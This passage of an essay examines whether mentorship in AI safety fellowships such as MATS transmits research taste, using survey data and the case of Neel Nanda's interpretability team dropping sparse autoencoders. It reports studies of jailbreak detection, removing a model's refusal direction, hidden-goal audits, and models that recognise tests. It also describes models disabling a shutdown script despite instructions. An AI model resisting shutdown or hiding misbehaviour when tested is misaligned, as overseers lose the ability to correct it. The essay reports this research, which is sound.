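| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
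| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In all four cohorts, trainees who extended were more likely to have published at least one paper. They had more time to work and less of their mentor's attention, which suggests that time matters a lot. But mentors had already endorsed them and their projects, so many would probably have published more anyway. Comparisons between cohorts are also unreliable, because the later ones have had less time to publish.

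### One winter, before and after

The most detailed survey covers the 63 scholars of winter 2023–24. At the start and end of the programme, they named their obstacles to a successful career in alignment research. The obstacles that shrank most were mentorship, collaborators, experience with a specific agenda, and writing grant proposals. Funding became a larger obstacle, and more than 60 per cent still named their publication record at the end.

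Scholars' improvement in grant writing probably came more from ordinary teaching than from mentors. At the start, 69 per cent of scholars felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a proposal, and by the end 82 per cent felt confident or very confident. MATS credits workshops and a written assignment modelled on a real grant application.

Scholars also rated their own abilities from one to ten at both points. Their average score for research taste rose by 1.35, compared with 1.53 for technical depth and 1.93 for knowledge of the field's agendas. On the taste scale, a score of five meant a scholar could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and an eight meant they could usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone.

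A gain of 1.35 in ten weeks is respectable if the ratings are accurate. But scholars were rating how independent they felt, and someone who has just adopted a mentor's framing may find it much easier to see which directions look fruitful, whether or not the framing is good. Real progress can also lower a score. Some scholars rated their depth or breadth lower at the end, and MATS suggests they may have realised how incomplete their earlier understanding was.

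Thirty-eight per cent of scholars chose mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme, and about 30 per cent chose their peers. This is roughly what Collins's idea of learning by immersion would predict, though it doesn't show what the scholars learned from their mentors or peers.

### What alumni credit

MATS (2026), an analysis of the fellowship's selection process dated 10 May 2026, gives more recent figures. It uses internal application files, mentors' evaluations and alumni records, but lists no author. A remark about saving a data problem "to project memory" suggests that an AI coding assistant did part of the work.

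Some of MATS's summaries also contradict their tables. For example, *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that application information explains less than 25 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings, but its table gives 34 per cent for one cohort and 26 per cent for another. The tables are more reliable than the summaries, but they also need checking.

The same problem affects the survey of alumni from the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 respondents. MATS counted how many credited each of several benefits:

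| Benefit | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Alumni name skill more often than any other single benefit. The accompanying summary says that connections and credentials dominate and that alumni name skill less often, but that is true only if one adds together the mentions of the résumé, connections and references, which total 75. If alumni could choose more than one benefit, the same person might account for three of those mentions.

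Either way, the survey gives the defense only modest support. Skill matters to alumni, but the survey answer combines research skill with technical skill, so it could mean better judgment or faster coding. It also doesn't show who taught them those skills. The 21 mentions of a mentor's reference are easier to interpret, and they fit what hiring managers told MATS Research about the weight of a trusted colleague's endorsement.

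Alumni chose whether to answer, and MATS warns that those who did were disproportionately engaged and successful. Its 2024 alumni survey had the same weakness, with 72 respondents and a response rate of 46 per cent. People who left the field disappointed have little reason to answer a survey about how the programme helped them.

MATS says about 80 per cent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of that programme's participants plausibly become safety researchers. AI Safety Camp also gives people a mentor, but its projects last only a few weeks and it mainly introduces newcomers to the field.

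The gap between the two programmes is weak evidence about mentoring because they start with such different people. MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants in summer 2026. In winter 2023–24, 24 per cent of scholars said they would otherwise have done alignment research alone, and another 13 per cent said they would have done it with a mentor. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* describes a dataset that Chris Clay assembled of more than 600 alumni from nine fellowships. In January 2024 Clay asked for someone to estimate how many of them would have entered the field anyway, but the essay reports finding no such estimate.

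### Do mentors' ratings predict anything?

If mentors have good judgment that they can't put into words, their opinion of a trainee should predict how the trainee does later. MATS asks mentors to score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. Taste is not one of the four, although mentors rated it separately in winter 2023–24.

MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the four scores mentors give fellows. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work marks the fellow up on everything. The mentor's overall impression may also depend on how far the fellow agrees with them about what matters. If two fellows do equally careful work, but one works within the mentor's framing and the other doubts it, they might get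 different scores, and the records couldn't show why.

The main findings of the selection analysis do not include a test of mentors' ratings against later output. The closest evidence comes from reviewers' grades of the research plans that fellows write during the programme. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared these grades with mentors' ratings. The rank correlation, which is zero for unrelated rankings and one for identical rankings, was 0.23 in winter 2024–25, 0.11 the following summer and 0.06 in the cohort after that. The grades' correlation with whether fellows later published was close to zero in all three cohorts.

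The reviewers and the mentors barely agreed on who was doing well. The mentors may have seen something that a written plan doesn't reveal, which would support the defense of concentrated mentorship. Or the two groups may have been judging different qualities, or one of them may have been judging badly. Comparing the mentors' ratings with what fellows produced two years later would help to decide between these explanations, and MATS has both sets of records.

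Other results are compatible with tacit skill but do not show that it exists. In three cohorts, scores on a general coding test strongly predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Mentors may care about something the test misses. However, most of the people who got in could code well, so their scores varied little, which could also explain the weak relationship.

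Information from applications did somewhat better at predicting publications. In a typical cohort, a statistical model ranked a fellow who later published above one who didn't about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. MATS fitted and tested these models on the same few dozen people, so the models probably look more accurate than they are. In the two most recent cohorts analysed, applicants' earlier publication records contributed most to the predictions, and MATS mentors had no part in creating those records.

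A better test of the defense would measure research taste before and after training. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a scored test that about 394 applicants took in 2026, which could serve as the first measurement. Giving fellows a new version at the end, with graders from outside their stream, would show whether their judgment had improved in a way that people other than their mentor could recognise.

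### Mentors, agendas or employers

With about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, MATS doesn't look like a programme in which a few masters train everybody. The ratio is an imperfect measure of concentration, because several mentors may share one stream and fellows may be spread unevenly. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda took 10 of the 63 scholars into the research phase. But 16 of the 23 mentors that winter were new to the programme, so MATS wasn't relying on the same small group every time.

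According to MATS's account of how it selected mentors for winter 2024–25, the median scholar that winter had a mentor with three scholars, counting co-mentors as one mentor, up from two in the previous programme. Concentration had increased slightly, but scholars were still spread fairly widely across mentors.

The same account counts against the claim that mentors are scarce. MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together wanted 223 scholars, but it expected to accept only 80 scholars. A year earlier, 95 per cent of its mentors had said that another scholar would take time from their own projects. Even so, in winter 2024–25 far more people were willing to mentor than MATS could use.

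Willing mentors are not necessarily good ones. Twelve advisors rated the mentor applicants, and MATS generally accepted those who scored at least seven out of ten. It also accepted some who scored between five and seven to broaden the range of research, partly to offset possible biases among the advisors. A defender of concentrated mentorship could reply that the best mentors are still few. The case for concentration would then depend on how much more a fellow learns from a mentor rated nine than from one rated six, which these figures don't measure.

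Influence is also concentrated in the twelve advisors. MATS listed about 100 candidates for the role, invited about 30 and used the 12 who were available. The median prospective mentor got four reviews. The agendas on offer therefore depend heavily on what these 12 people find promising, which is presumably one reason MATS looked for advisors from different subfields.

The records show clearer concentration in research agendas. In winter 2023–24, 52 per cent of scholars' final presentations were on interpretability, and 37 per cent of all presentations were on mechanistic interpretability. MATS thought this was too much. It had about 60 scholars in a field it estimated at roughly 500 technical researchers, and it worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally steer the whole field. It planned to move towards evaluations, scalable oversight and control,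 and a year later it accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor. It could select mentors by agenda because more had applied than it needed.

Employers may be the most concentrated of the three. In an earlier recruitment notice, MATS said that more than 200 alumni were working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organisations. All eight also appear in MATS's 2026 list of its mentors' organisations. The same few institutions therefore supply many of the mentors and later hire many of the trainees, so a fellow who changes mentors may still be learning what counts as good research at one of these institutions.

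Their share remains unclear. Recruitment notices tend to name the most attractive employers, and "other organisations" could cover a lot of people. The alumni survey doesn't resolve this. Its table puts 94 per cent of the 18 respondents whose latest phase was the summer 2025 extension at AI safety organisations, and 100 per cent at frontier labs. Someone on a lab's safety team could count as both, but it is hard to believe that all 18 had jobs at frontier labs when they had barely finished the main programme.

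### Do alumni stay on their mentor's agenda?

Fellows start close to their mentor's agenda by design. In winter 2023–24, the most common arrangement was for mentors to shape their fellows' projects, and some assigned topics outright. Some fellows stay with the agenda because a mentor gives them a job. Vanessa Kosoy, a mentor that winter, said that a researcher from an earlier cohort had been hired to work on her agenda. A fellow who wants an extension also needs the mentor's endorsement, which could discourage an early change of direction, though the records don't show that it does.

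Jesse Hoogland joined MATS in winter 2022–23 as a scholar in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, where he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped to organise two conferences that led to a new agenda called developmental interpretability, and he now directs Timaeus, an organisation that pursues it. By winter 2023–24, both he and Hubinger were MATS mentors.

Hoogland's career shows that a trainee can leave the mentor's agenda and start another within about a year, but it is weaker evidence that he left the mentor's framing. Someone who worries that an AI could learn to deceive people has an obvious reason to study how its behaviour forms during training, so the new agenda may rest on some of the same assumptions. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of his judgment came from Hubinger, from his peers or from the mathematics he read.

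Apollo Research is harder to classify. MATS lists it among the organisations that alumni co-founded, and it is known for testing whether advanced models deceive their developers. Whether this work continues the founders' training or departs from it depends on which mentors they had in MATS and what those mentors were working on. Founding a new organisation does not by itself show a change of agenda, and researchers can also change agendas without leaving their jobs.

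MATS says around 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. These founders are probably unusually independent, and their stories are the easiest to find, but the other 90 per cent matter more for the field's diversity.

### The missing measure

To find out whether training ties people to an agenda, one would compare each fellow's later work with the mentor's, much as Woo and Shibayama did with dissertations. Let s be the similarity between two bodies of writing, from zero to one. A simple score for fellow i, t years after the programme, would be

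Pᵢ(t) = s(Wᵢ(t), Mᵢ) − s(Wᵢ(t), Oᵢ)

where Wᵢ(t) is what the fellow wrote in that year, Mᵢ is what the mentor had written by the end of the programme, and Oᵢ is what the cohort's other mentors had written by then. A positive score means that the fellow's work is still closer to their own mentor's than to everyone else's. Papers written jointly with the mentor should be left out.

The score needs to be measured at least three times. A measurement before the programme would show how much of the resemblance already existed. A second, after two years, would cover fellows who had finished an extension and settled into a job, and a third, after five years, would show whether they had since moved on. Repeating the comparison with the mentor's later papers would also help, because a fellow who follows a mentor to a new agenda would otherwise look independent.

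MATS's publication tracker has 584 entries, so someone could already calculate the two-year figure for the winter 2023–24 cohort. The five-year figure can't be calculated until 2029. Both would miss alumni whose employers don't publish their work, and would measure topics rather than framings.

The remaining difficulty is that fellows and mentors choose each other. Kidd has discussed admitting MATS applicants at random, and he thinks this would pose more risk to the wider world than to the applicants, presumably because the field might lose good research. Randomly assigning admitted applicants to streams would be much less risky. MATS already ranks applicants by stream and matches each successful one to a single place. When mentors in two streams want the same applicant about equally and the applicant has no strong preference, MATS could assign the applicant at random. Nobody would lose a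 place, and after a few cohorts the fellows' later papers would show how much the choice of mentor had influenced what they worked on.

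## A case report: an interpretability group that changed its agenda

No programme has yet run that experiment. The nearest substitute is the case of Neel Nanda, who learned interpretability partly from Chris Olah and supervised about 50 junior researchers. He later changed his mind about the agenda he had trained them on and gave up the aim that had drawn him to the field. If his trainees' skills had depended on the old framing, those skills should have lost much of their value when he dropped it.

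### The original aim

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, Nanda traces his interest to Olah's work on image models. Olah had found neurons that responded to curves, and others that responded to all kinds of pictures connected with Donald Trump. Olah later became Nanda's boss at Anthropic, where researchers on the Transformer Circuits agenda applied the same approach to language models. They aimed to reverse-engineer a network, working out what each part does and how the parts fit together. Nanda knew this might well fail, but thought the possible benefit justified trying.

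One early result made the ambition look realistic. Nanda studied a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. He found that it treated numbers as angles and combined them with trigonometric identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

where a and b are the angles for the two numbers. An angle that passes a full circle starts again from zero, as modular addition requires.

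This was close to an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, a solved problem that others could extend. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists a 2023 paper in which Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda reverse-engineered networks that had learned a wider family of operations. Nanda says he began that project with a hypothesis and found what looked like good evidence for it, but later work showed that they had got some things wrong.

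### Sparse autoencoders

Large language models are harder to analyze, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model uses far more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. It represents each concept as a direction in the space of those numbers, and the directions overlap.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that tries to recover the directions. It rewrites the model's list of numbers at some layer, x, as

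x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a direction the SAE has learned, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. The f values are called latents. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing x accurately and penalises it for using many latents at once, so almost all of them are zero for any one piece of text. Researchers then read the texts that activate a latent and try to name the concept it stands for.

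Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the names against, so researchers compared SAEs by how accurately they reproduced x with a given number of active latents. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that scored better. But the team couldn't say what a smaller error meant if it was still well above zero, and Nanda doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year.

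Later work gave a good reason to distrust the score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

### A test with a right answer

The DeepMind team eventually tried SAEs on a task that might be useful in its own right. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, wanted to detect harmful requests even when the user had added a jailbreak, wording designed to stop a model from refusing. They compared SAEs with linear probes, an old method that takes little compute. A linear probe learns a weight for each number in x from labelled examples, then classifies the request by the weighted sum of those numbers.

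They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests, because a probe that could use only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training examples. They trained the probes on about 4,000 examples with four jailbreaks, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with two new jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat that text in capitals.

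The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe restricted to one SAE latent couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the SAE's reconstruction of x, which suggests the SAE had lost relevant information.

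The team did use SAEs to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before the comparison. The linear probe therefore benefited from the SAE work, although Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem by other means.

As Smith and colleagues say, one failed task wouldn't have justified a change of agenda. They gave more weight to similar results from several projects. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes under difficult conditions and found none in which they consistently beat simpler methods. Joshua Engels had been one of Nanda's MATS scholars. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that promising results kept disappearing once they built a strong baseline. They also say that they "really wanted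 SAEs to win", which makes their negative finding more credible.

The best counterexample came from Anthropic, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. One of the teams with access to an SAE won easily. But the teams also had a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so some solutions were essentially clever document searches. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were worth keeping for exploration, but that the field had probably invested too much in them.

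### Proxy tasks

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announcing that it no longer aimed for complete reverse-engineering. Nanda presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. MATS dates his growing pessimism about complete reverse-engineering to mid-2024, and in the summer of 2025 he was telling prospective trainees that his interests had changed.

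Under the new approach, a researcher starts with a safety goal that concerns future systems, then chooses a task on today's models that gives objective feedback about progress towards it. The team calls this a proxy task. For example, someone who wants to know whether future models behave differently when they are being tested can try to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

Anthropic had done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's existing tests found a misalignment rate of zero, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team made a steering vector from two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. Subtracting it while the model ran raised the measured rate to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this vector. The vector could also have contained something related to misbehaviour, which would have raised the rate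 artificially. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks anyone using the method has to check.

The pivot changed the group's target problem and how it judged progress, so it counts as a change of agenda and of part of the framing. But the researchers still ran experiments on trained language models and still hoped to make advanced AI safe. Their experience is therefore much more relevant to transfer between neighbouring agendas than to a move from interpretability to alignment theory.

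### What they kept and what they dropped

The team says its members' "skills, tools and tastes" transfer well to problems outside classic interpretability. It cites their experience in manipulating a model's internals, explaining particular behaviours in depth, and finding things nobody thought to look for. It also stresses their habit of considering several hypotheses and designing experiments to distinguish between them. The team argues that choosing controls for an experiment on a model's internals is not very different from choosing which words of a prompt to change.

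One example of this is a study of shutdown resistance. Palisade Research had shown that models working on maths problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a member of Nanda's team, read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and suspected that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. He changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade later found that some other models still occasionally resisted with this wording.

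Most of Nanda's account of research taste applies to this study, including noticing an alternative explanation and designing an experiment to test it, and none of this required reverse-engineering. But Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone listening could do similar work on an openly available model. If that's right, the skill that transferred may be a general scientific one that many people outside the field already have. Nanda had thought the self-preservation might be real, while his manager had found the case boring from the start, so the manager's initial judgment was better than the interpretability specialist's.

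The team also named habits it wanted to lose. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, interpretability researchers, including the team itself, are drawn to elaborate methods when prompting or a simple probe would do. The team now tries the simple method first. It no longer accepts reconstruction error as a measure of progress, or assumes that studying a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than reading its output. It gives open-ended exploration a deadline, ideally two weeks, and requires stronger justification for work on toy models and very small ones such as GPT-2 Small.

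In early 2024, a trainee could have mistaken several things on that list for good taste. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, his 2025 call for applicants, Nanda says his main role is to "lend you my research taste" while trainees develop their own. Trainees who relied on his taste during 2024 also took on his enthusiasm for SAEs.

### What his trainees published

Nanda's publication list has 46 entries, some of them workshop and conference versions of the same paper. The phrase "sparse autoencoders" appears in none of the 5 titles from 2023, 6 of the 18 from 2024, 5 of the 17 from 2025 and none of the 5 from 2026. The 2026 papers include work on how models reason, whether narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, and how to steer models that recognise tests.

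Much of the change came from new people, although the group appears to have followed its leader. Four of the five 2026 papers have first authors who appear nowhere earlier on the list. Nanda had told applicants that he would be more excited about proposals that matched his interests, so a new topic could come from recruiting different people, even if no earlier trainee changed direction.

Researchers who appear on both sides of the change are more informative. Chughtai started with reverse-engineering in 2023. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists him at Apollo Research in January 2025, but by December he had co-written the pivot post. Arthur Conmy and Robert Krzyzanowski worked with Nanda on SAEs in 2024 and on whether models' written reasoning is honest in 2025. Conmy, a former MATS scholar, now leads a team under Nanda that applies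 interpretability to practical problems. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) names eight authors of the pivot post, including Conmy and Engels.

Some trainees were already doing the new kind of work before their mentor announced the change. In 2024 Andy Arditi led a paper showing that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses a request. The method was simple, and anyone could check the paper's prediction that removing the direction would stop the refusals. Nanda says Arditi did basically all the work. Trainees also produced some of the evidence against the old approach. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and others published a paper with Nanda arguing that SAEs do not find a model's basic units.

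The group was less uniform than its announcements suggest. Bussmann and Leask kept working on the subject afterwards. Bussmann led work on an improved SAE, and Leask led work on an alternative that needs less compute. Oscar Obeso, one of Arditi's coauthors, went from studying the refusal direction to using SAEs to find out how models represent whether they recognize a person or place.

We can't tell from the order of the papers who persuaded whom. Nanda was an author of all of them and may have proposed the critical projects himself. The list also leaves out everything his former trainees wrote without him, where a lasting disagreement would be easiest to see. According to the pivot post, members of the group disagreed about how much room to leave for curiosity-driven research, but we can't tell from the post who held which view.

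### Defenders of the older aim

Four days after the pivot post, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, replied that the ambitious programme was not over. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, and ambitious interpretability to using a full debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also argues that advanced AI will probably differ from current models, and that researchers who don't know why a method works won't know when it will stop working.

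Gao rejects the idea that only the pragmatic approach has good feedback. Researchers can test an explanation by replacing part of a model's activity with what the explanation predicts, or by disabling everything it leaves out, and seeing whether performance falls. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with over two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models it had trained to be easy to interpret. Gao also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests.

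One commenter doubted that anyone could hold enough of a large model's detail in mind to understand it fully, but still wanted people to work on most of the projects Gao described. Nanda had commented on a draft of Gao's essay, and his team says ambitious work should continue as one of several bets. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side has noticed something important but missed something else. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* still expresses confidence that people can engineer frontier systems to be understandable, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in that view.

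Richard Ngo objects more fundamentally that asking in advance how research will help steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton could hardly have predicted what mechanics would make possible. He worries that a younger generation will give up on understanding intelligence without knowing what it is losing. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. If Ngo is right, a mentor's change of framing can harm the field more than the loss of the projects he stops, because later trainees may never see anyone pursue the abandoned aim well.

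Another commenter blamed the field's long devotion to reverse-engineering on "genius worship culture" around Olah. Nanda's milder explanation is that interpretability began with small groups trying to persuade sceptics that a model's internals were worth studying, and that these founder effects left a bias towards fine detail and complete understanding. Both accounts support the rival worry that a few early researchers can set a framing for many who come later, and suggest that the framing can last for years after good arguments against it are available. Nanda's team thanks Shah for having been right about many of its conclusions "well before we were".

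### Craft or loyalty

One reading of this history is that the craft remained useful after the agenda changed. People who had learned to reverse-engineer networks also did good work on written reasoning and evaluation awareness, and some of them used their craft to show that their own tools were weaker than they had hoped. Another reading is that the trainees followed their mentor. He supervised their papers, chose among their applications and employed some of them, so they had strong reasons to adopt his new agenda whether or not their skills suited it.

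Both readings can be true, since a trainee can follow a mentor and also bring real skill. A third possibility is that everyone responded to the same evidence. By 2025, models showed behaviours that researchers had only imagined before, and simple methods were working on them. Lindsey's team, at another company, reached similar methods, though Lindsey finds objective tasks more useful for checking a result at the end than for guiding the research.

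Trainees who had left Nanda's supervision before mid-2024 could help separate these explanations. If they changed agenda when he did, while comparable interpretability researchers trained by others saw the same results and kept theirs, his influence would be the likelier cause. If they pursued different agendas and still did good work, the craft would seem to transfer without his framing. Judging the quality of their work would require reviewers from outside the lineage. It would also require a comparison with equally experienced machine learning researchers who had never studied interpretability, since success on a proxy task could come from general ability.

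Nanda is the best example in this lineage of keeping a mentor's craft while dropping the mentor's framing. Gao counts Anthropic's current circuit-tracing work as part of the ambitious programme, so Nanda's former employer still pursues a version of the aim he gave up. But Nanda changed his mind after several years of research, when he had his own team at a wealthy company. A fellow three months into a first project has much less experience to carry over.

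Cases like this one are also easier to find when they end well. As one reader commented under the announcement, most people pivot quietly. A group whose skills proved useless on its new agenda would have had little reason to publish a guide for others.

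## Tests on language models: can research taste be learned from text?

Nanda's trainees read papers, ran experiments and talked to him during the same months, so it is hard to tell which gave them their judgment. Language models allow a cleaner comparison because they learn from text and scored practice tasks, without an apprenticeship. If a model could judge research as well as an experienced researcher, that skill would not require personal contact, and the defense would lose its second premise.

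A model's failure would prove much less, since models make mistakes that no human reader would. Models also learn from more than reading, because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. This is a little like getting brief verdicts from thousands of strangers.

The results depend heavily on whether a test measures the ability to carry out a project someone else has chosen, to improve a method against a score, or to choose what to work on.

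### Carrying out a project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

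They rejected both. On a scale from one to six, the personas paper got a two and the other paper a one.

The agents did the engineering well, and needed very little help to review the literature, repair broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents' problems began when early tests gave disappointing results. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other discarded six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind requested could exist, an inference its reviewer called "a huge leap".

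Automated reviewers had already pointed out in writing many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, partly because the reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones and the agents treated them as similarly important.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. However, they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures.

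### Improving a method against a score

Agents do much better when they can measure their progress with a numerical score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended this approach to ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Anthropic had published the work in August 2026 under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. An agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, and received a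 score. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

where s is the trained model's result, s₀ is the untrained model's result and 1 is a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of c across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. On all ten problems, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen.

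For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had each written a paper on at least one of the ten problems, and could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the scores. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. The scoring rule was probably also hard on single attempts, since neglecting one benchmark was enough for a zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies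 might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

Another comparison in the same study is more relevant to mentoring. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets reached similar scores, so the researcher's idea made no clear difference. But agents given an idea could abandon it after a fair trial, and the others had still read a survey of published research.

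That survey seems to have helped. Without it, the agents achieved about 21 per cent of the possible improvement on sycophancy, compared with about 29 per cent with it, though this compares only one run of each kind. The agents also relied heavily on established methods. For jailbreaks, they used the refusal direction that Andy Arditi, Nanda and others published in 2024. Readers who had never had contact with one mentor's circle could now use a discovery made there.

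So once a problem has a good benchmark, reading and repeated trials can replace much of a mentor's help in improving a method. Building the benchmark is a different skill, and in this study people built it. They decided which failures mattered and what would count as less deception or sycophancy. Such decisions are much of what the defense means by conceptual judgment.

### Choosing the next experiment

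*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tests a smaller choice, that of what to do after a promising first result. The researchers took four alignment papers (*Model Spec Midtraining*, *Prefill Awareness*, *Alignment Pretraining* and *Conditional Misalignment*), left the main finding of each visible and hid the follow-up experiments. Seven models each proposed between 4 and 64 experiments. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the seven, judged whether each proposal changed the same factor in the same way as a hidden experiment.

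| Paper | Hidden experiments | Best model's average, 4 proposals | Best model's average, 64 proposals | Found by any counted model, 64 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 7 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The results for four proposals are probably a better guide to taste than the results for 64, which the researchers emphasise, because a human team can run only a few of the experiments it thinks of. On *Prefill Awareness*, which asks whether models notice text that someone has inserted into their replies, the best model matched 3.2 hidden experiments with four proposals, out of a maximum of four. On *Model Spec Midtraining*, the models together eventually matched every hidden experiment, but the best model matched only 2.2 with its first four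 proposals.

*Conditional Misalignment* was the hardest to predict. Its visible finding was that a model trained on a mix of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes seemed well behaved until a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the seven hidden experiments involved inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad examples with an instruction to behave badly, hoping it will behave well when the instruction is absent. None of the tested models connected the visible finding to inoculation prompting. Showing them one of the inoculation findings helped only slightly.

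A researcher with good taste might not have made the connection either. GPT-5.5 proposed making the fish recipes safe and the others poisonous, to see whether the effect depended on that particular cue. This sounds like a useful experiment, but it counted as a miss because the test measures how well models predict what particular researchers did. It isn't clear how many human experts could have done better.

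The test's check for memorised papers also had a problem. A commenter pointed out that it had flagged a model as having memorised a paper that came out after the model's release. One of the researchers agreed that the check was poor, though neither thought memorisation explained the results. Because of this problem, the last column leaves out two models for *Alignment Pretraining*.

Some evidence suggests that models usually do worse when they depart from human ideas. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the work of human research communities in four areas. The models reached only about 18 per cent of the human level at matching the communities' ideas. They often chose the same tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from models gave the lowest marks to proposals whose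 ideas appeared in no human paper. This suggests that the models were mostly missing good directions rather than finding neglected ones. But the experts may have shared their community's framing, which would have made good ideas from outside it harder to recognise.

### Judging which proposal is better

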